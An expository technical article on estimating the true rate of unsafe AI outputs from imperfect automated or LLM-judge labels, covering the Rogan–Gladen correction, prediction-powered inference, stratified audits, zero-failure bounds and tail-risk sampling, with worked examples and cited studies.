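The share of outputs that a method labels unsafe can be far from the share that is unsafe, even if nearly all of its labels are correct. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 outputs in a collection (1%) are unsafe. The propagated labels have a sensitivity (recall) of 90%. Their specificity is 97%, meaning they mark 97% of the safe outputs as safe.

| | Unsafe | Safe | Total |
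|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 2,970 | 3,870 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 96,030 | 96,130 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

About 97% of these labels are correct, but only 23% of the flagged outputs are unsafe. There are 99 safe outputs for every unsafe one, so a 3% error rate on the safe outputs produces about three times as many false alarms as correct flags. An evaluator who uses the flagged share as the failure rate would report 3.87%, nearly four times the true rate of 1%.

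Someone who only wants examples of failures can use these labels as they are, much as SYNAPSE-G uses its scores. Reading 500 flagged outputs would turn up about 116 unsafe ones, compared with 5 in a random 500. Estimating a failure rate takes more care, because false alarms that nobody reads stay in the count. The methods below all correct the count with human labels. The calculations assume that the evaluator can collect 500 of these labels in addition to the seeds.

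### Correcting for known error rates

If θ is the true failure rate, the flagged share p is made up of unsafe outputs that the method catches and safe outputs that it flags by mistake:

p = Se × θ + (1 − Sp) × (1 − θ)

where Se is the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

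θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

In the example, this is (0.0387 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.0087 / 0.87, or 1%. But the result depends heavily on the specificity.

| Specificity assumed | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---|
| 96% | below zero |
| 96.5% | 0.4% |
| 97% (correct) | 1.0% |
| 97.5% | 1.6% |
| 98% | 2.1% |

A mistake about the sensitivity does much less damage. Taking it as 80% instead of 90% changes the estimate only from 1.0% to 1.1%.

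A random sample of 500 outputs contains about 495 safe ones, which give an estimate of the specificity with a standard error of 0.77 percentage points. An evaluator could therefore easily get any of the results in the table. The standard error of the corrected rate is about 0.89 percentage points, almost as large as the rate itself.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies this correction to 65,704 pairs of comments from scientific peer reviews to estimate how often two reviewers make a similar point. Its classifier correctly recognized 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs, which gives a specificity of 96.8% and a false-alarm rate of 3.2%. The study sets the corrected rate to zero whenever the classifier marks fewer than 3.2% of pairs as similar. With only 94 pairs, the actual false-alarm rate could plausibly be between 1% and 9%. In a safety evaluation, a corrected rate of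 zero would be misleading, because it means only that false alarms could account for everything the method flagged, and some of the flagged outputs could still be real failures.

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend the Rogan–Gladen correction for LLM judges and provide a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty about the judge's error rates. In simulations of a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, with 1,000 judged answers and 200 human labels, their 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals based on the raw judgements almost never contained it, except at a few values of the true rate where false positives and false negatives cancelled out.

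Lee and colleagues also worked out when a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than the human labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both have to be at least 85%, even when half of the answers are correct. Their formula gives a much higher requirement for rare failures, about 99% at a failure rate of 1%. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers, and none was accurate enough. Claude Opus 4.6 was among those that came closest. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini met the requirement.

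Outside knowledge about the error rates can make the estimate more precise. For instance, *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) combines human and judge labels by maximum likelihood, with limits on the judge's error rates. Such limits would have to be very narrow to help in the example, where a change of half a percentage point in specificity changes the estimated failure rate by more than half.

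### Adding the average error

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced, doesn't need separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. It measures the average error of the labels on an audit sample and adds it to the flagged share:

θ = p + (1/m) Σ (Y_i − Ŷ_i)

Here m is the size of the audit sample, Y_i is 1 if the human labels output i unsafe and 0 otherwise, and Ŷ_i is the corresponding value for the propagated label. A false alarm contributes −1 and a missed failure contributes +1. If the 500 audit outputs include 15 false alarms and no missed failures, the average error is −3 percentage points and the estimate is 3.87% − 3.00% = 0.87%.

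If the audit sample is random, the PPI estimate is right on average, however bad the propagated labels are. In all the applications that Angelopoulos and colleagues tried, intervals from the uncorrected predictions missed the true value. But PPI can be less precise than ignoring the propagated labels and counting the unsafe outputs in the audit. The number of false alarms in an audit of 500 typically varies by about four from one sample to the next, and each changes the estimate by 0.2 points, so the standard error is about 0.77 points. Counting gives a standard error of √(0.01 × 0.99 / 500), or 0.45 points. PPI is less precise here because the number of false alarms varies more than the number of failures.

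A later version, *PPI++* (2023), solves this by giving the propagated labels a weight λ:

θ = Ȳ + λ (p − p_audit)

where Ȳ is the share of audit outputs that the human labels unsafe and p_audit is the flagged share within the audit. With λ = 1 this is the original method, and with λ = 0 it is the audit alone. For labels with two classes, the best λ is close to the share of unsafe outputs among the flagged ones minus the share among the rest, here 0.23. Suppose that 25 of the 500 audit outputs are flagged. That is 5%, compared with 3.87% in the whole collection, so the audit contains too many suspicious outputs by chance. The method lowers the estimate by 0.23 × 1.13 = 0.26 points to compensate.

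The standard error is now about 0.40 points, the same as an audit of about 630 outputs would give without propagated labels. In practice the gain may be smaller, because the evaluator has to estimate the weight λ from an audit with only about 19 flagged outputs. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) also notes that the estimate is guaranteed to be right on average only if the weight is fixed in advance.

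*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that with large samples, PPI is more precise than Rogan–Gladen unless the labels are perfect, and that PPI++ with the best weight is at least as precise as PPI. It also compares the methods on human votes from Chatbot Arena for Claude Opus 4 and three rival models, with 414 to 494 votes for each pair. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, and the audit sample was a random tenth of the votes. The table gives the widths of the 90% intervals for the win rate. The last row is calculated from the number of human votes in the audit and isn't from the paper.

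| Method | Average width of the interval (points) | How often it contained the true win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 76–96 | 100% |
| PPI | 35–44 | slightly more than 90% |
| PPI++ | 27–30 | about 90% |
| Human votes alone (calculated) | about 23–26 | about 90% |

A win rate can only lie between 0 and 100%, so the Rogan–Gladen intervals are almost useless. The raw judge scores were worse, since their intervals never contained the true win rate in some comparisons. The judges don't seem to have improved on the 41 to 49 human votes, which agrees with Lee and colleagues' finding on votes from the same website. Chen and colleagues simulated true rates between 10% and 90%, so their results don't cover rare failures.

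### Reading more of the flagged outputs

A random audit uses most of its labels on outputs that are almost certainly safe. A stratified audit instead draws separate random samples from the flagged outputs and from the rest, then weights the results by the size of each group:

θ = W_f × u_f + W_r × u_r

W_f and W_r are the shares of the collection that are flagged and not flagged, here 0.0387 and 0.9613. u_f and u_r are the shares of the flagged and unflagged samples found to be unsafe, which should be near 23% and 0.1%.

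Dividing the labels in proportion to W√(u(1 − u)), which is larger for groups that are big or mixed, gives the most precise estimate. This quantity is 0.0163 for the flagged outputs and 0.0310 for the rest, so 173 of the 500 labels should go to the flagged outputs and 327 to the rest, which gives a standard error of about 0.21 percentage points. The evaluator doesn't know u_f and u_r beforehand, but a rough guess is enough, since even an equal division gives a standard error of 0.22 points.

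| Method, with 500 human labels | Standard error (points) | Size of a random audit with the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.89 | 125 |
| PPI | 0.77 | 165 |
| Random audit alone | 0.45 | 500 |
| PPI++ | 0.40 | 630 |
| Stratified audit | 0.21 | 2,200 |

The improvement over PPI++ comes entirely from the choice of which outputs to label. If the evaluator labeled 19 flagged outputs and 481 of the rest, in proportion to the sizes of the two groups, the standard error would be 0.40 again.

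Savings this large depend on failures being rare and concentrated among the flagged outputs. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) considered a case where the judge explained 80% of the variation in ratings in one group and 10% in another. Reviewing a larger share of the second group reduced the total number of human reviews needed by at most 12.9%.

*Lumen-bench* (2026), a safety test for language models that use tools, uses weighting by group to estimate how often responses are harmful. A judge sorted 16,822 responses into four types and classified 94.8% as harmful. One of the benchmark's creators then labelled 83 of the Portuguese responses. Weighting the labels by each type's frequency in the full set gave an estimated harmful share of 82.5%, with a 95% interval from 69.4% to 92.9%. The interval is wide partly because 38 of the 83 labels went to types that make up only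 5% of the responses. The estimate assumes that the judge makes the same errors in every language.

### When a sample contains no failures

The standard error of 0.21 points can be misleading because the estimate depends heavily on whether the sample of 327 unflagged outputs happens to include an unsafe one. The sample contains 0.34 unsafe outputs on average, and there is a 71% chance that it contains none. If it contains none, the formula counts every unflagged output in the collection as safe. With a typical result of 40 unsafe outputs among the 173 flagged ones, the estimate is then 0.9%, and the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.65% to 1.14%. If the sample contains one unsafe unflagged output, that output represents 294 in the collection, and the estimate rises to 1.2%.

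An exact calculation gives a very different upper limit, about 2.2% for the whole collection at 95% confidence or better. Finding no failures among 327 unflagged outputs is compatible, at 97.5% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 1.1% in that group. For the flagged outputs, the upper limit at the same confidence is about 30%. The overall limit is the sum of these two, each weighted by its group's share of the collection. This method is cautious because it assumes both groups are at their limits together, but it allows for failures that the sample missed.

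The difference matters most when propagation misses a whole group of failures. Suppose the collection contains another 400 unsafe outputs in a cluster that propagation labelled safe, which raises the true rate to 1.4%. There is still an 18% chance that the 327 unflagged outputs contain no failure. If they contain none, the evaluator would report an interval of about 0.65% to 1.14%, which excludes the true rate.

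Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) make the same criticism of small evaluations in general in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies the usual error bars for large samples, but the paper found that with fewer than a few hundred items, these error bars are usually much too small. For rare failures, even a few hundred items aren't enough, because the accuracy of the approximation depends on how many failures the sample contains. More sophisticated methods have the same problem. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026), which uses machine learning to choose which items people label, reports that its intervals contained the true value far less often than they should have on a data set of rare events.

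Experiments can hide this problem by choosing the labelled items more favourably than an evaluator could. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), one collection had 24 correct responses out of 100, so a random sample of five would contain no correct response about a quarter of the time. The experiments avoided this by selecting responses by their true class, with at least one from each, which an evaluator can't do before labelling the responses.

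### Why the seeds can't serve as the audit sample

An evaluator who has already labelled 500 seeds may want to use them to measure the errors too. This fails with the classical graph algorithm because it resets every seed to its human label. The average error on the seeds is therefore zero, so PPI makes no correction and the estimate stays at 3.87%.

Classifiers fitted to the seeds have a milder form of the same problem, because they tend to make fewer errors on the seeds than on other outputs. If a classifier had a specificity of 99% on the seeds and 97% elsewhere, the Rogan–Gladen correction would give (0.0387 − 0.01) / 0.89 = 3.2%.

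Evaluators often choose seeds that are varied, suspicious or close to known failures, so the share of unsafe outputs among the seeds is a poor estimate of the share in the whole collection. For example, if the seeds were 500 outputs that an earlier round had flagged, about 23% of them might be unsafe.

The simplest solution is to draw the audit sample at random from the outputs that aren't seeds, and not to use it for any decision about the method, including the choice of encoder, number of neighbours and cut-off. An evaluator who tries ten cut-offs on the audit sample and reports the one with the fewest errors will underestimate the error rate. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) likewise requires a separate validation set for choosing a judge, or a correction for the number of judges tried. Once the estimate is final, the audit labels can become seeds for another round of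 propagation, but the labels from that round will need a new audit.

Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, use the same labels both to train a model and to measure its errors. Their method, cross-prediction, divides the labelled items into groups, trains a model on all groups but one, and measures its errors on the group left out. It repeats this for every group and combines the results. An evaluator with 500 human labels could propagate from 400 at a time and check the results against the other 100. Zrnic and Candès report that this consistently gives more precise estimates than setting aside part of the labels for training. The basic method requires the labelled items to be chosen at random, so it doesn't work with seeds that someone picked because they looked suspicious.

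### Comparing two models

Errors in the labels don't necessarily cancel out when an evaluator compares two models. Suppose that models A and B both fail 1% of the time and that the method has 90% sensitivity on both, but its specificity is 97% on A and 96% on B, perhaps because B writes in a style that resembles the unsafe seeds. The method then flags 3.87% of A's outputs and 4.86% of B's. Correcting both rates with A's specificity makes the comparison worse, because the estimated failure rates become 1% for A and 2.1% for B.

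Reusing the error rates measured on one model's outputs for another model saves labels, and Lee and colleagues argue that Rogan–Gladen is well suited to it. If B failed 5% of the time and the method had the same sensitivity and specificity on B's outputs as on A's, it would flag 7.35% of B's outputs. Rogan–Gladen with A's error rates would give exactly 5%, while subtracting A's average error, as PPI does, would give about 4.5%. But this advantage depends on the error rates staying the same from one model to the next, and those of judges and activation probes often change when the model or the style of the answers changes.

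*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested what happens when the error rates differ. It compared the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on mathematics and biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, which has known answers. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge.

| | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
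| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw judgements | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −3.7 | −0.2 |
| PPI++, separate audits | −0.9 | +14.9 |

On the biology questions, the raw judgements and the shared correction both put the wrong model ahead, with 95% intervals that excluded zero. With separate error rates, the interval included zero but ran from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ put the right model ahead but overestimated its lead, and its interval of 6 to 24 points excluded the true difference. PPI++ should be right on average over many random audits, so an unrepresentative sample may have contributed to this error.

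Fiedler recommends reporting J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, for each model. J is the denominator of the Rogan–Gladen formula, so a small J magnifies errors in the numerator. On the biology questions, J was only 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, a clear warning. On the mathematics questions, J was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, a difference small enough to be chance, but the shared correction still produced a false lead for Qwen. A high J also doesn't guarantee a useful estimate of a rare failure. J was 0.87 in the constructed audit, where Rogan–Gladen performs worst.

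Comparing the failure rates of two models requires an audit of each. If both rates are near 1% and each model gets a stratified audit of 500 outputs, the standard error of the difference is about 0.30 percentage points, so a real difference must be around 0.6 points to be distinguishable from chance. With simple random audits of the same size, it must be about 1.2 points. Giving both models the same prompts and sampling their outputs in pairs can reduce the standard error further if the models tend to fail on the same prompts.

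### Certifying a low rate

Showing that a model rarely fails takes many labels, even if the labels are perfect and no failure turns up. Suppose that people read 500 random outputs and find all of them safe. If the true failure rate is r, the chance of this is (1 − r)^500. The highest rate that still has at least a 5% chance of producing such a clean sample solves

(1 − r)^500 = 0.05

which gives r = 0.6%. At 95% confidence, the evaluator can say only that the rate is below about 0.6%, which would still allow 600 unsafe outputs in a collection of 100,000. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of outputs, which gives the following requirements:

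| Rate to rule out | Random outputs to read, all safe | Reading time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 500 | 8 hours |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 50 hours |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 500 hours |

These figures assume that readers recognize every failure and that the sample comes from the whole collection. If readers recognize only 90% of failures, a clean sample of 500 allows a rate of up to 0.66%. If the sample comes only from unflagged outputs, it limits only the number of failures that the method missed, which is at most about 570 in the example. If the evaluator also reads all 3,870 flagged outputs, which takes about 65 hours, and finds the 900 unsafe ones, the total is at most about 1,470, or 1.5% of the collection.

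Feng and colleagues designed a test that uses judge labels to certify models. The user chooses a maximum acceptable failure rate, and the test uses the judge's sensitivity and specificity to convert it into a maximum share of outputs that the judge may flag. The test then lowers this maximum to allow for uncertainty in the sensitivity and specificity. It is meant to have at most a 5% chance of certifying a model whose failure rate is too high. In experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and chatbot answers, the test stayed within this limit. With accurate judges, it also certified more of the acceptable models than a test based on human labels alone, although methods based on PPI usually did even better.

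For rare failures, the human labels alone can be the better choice. Suppose the limit is 2% and the true rate is 1%, as in the constructed audit. A direct test passes the model if at most 4 of 500 random outputs are unsafe, which happens 44% of the time. Feng and colleagues' formula gives their test only about a 29% chance of passing it. Their test would beat the direct test only if the specificity of the propagated labels reached nearly 99.6%. Feng and colleagues also warn that their approximations may be inaccurate for rare failures and suggest exact limits instead.

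A low failure rate in one collection also applies only to the prompts and number of answers in that collection. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) repeatedly gave models 313 harmful requests and found that for some of them, harmful answers appeared only after 10,000 or more attempts. If a model gives a harmful answer to a request once in 10,000 times, a sample of 500 answers has a 95% chance of containing no harmful ones, but a million users making that request would get about 100.

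The paper's solution is importance sampling, which draws answers from a second, less safe model and weights each by how much more or less likely the tested model is to give it. If a harmful answer has a probability of 1% under the unsafe model and 0.001% under the tested one, it counts as a thousandth of a failure. This method needs far fewer samples to measure a very low rate, but the unsafe model has to produce the same kinds of harmful answer as the tested one, because the estimate leaves out any kind it never produces.
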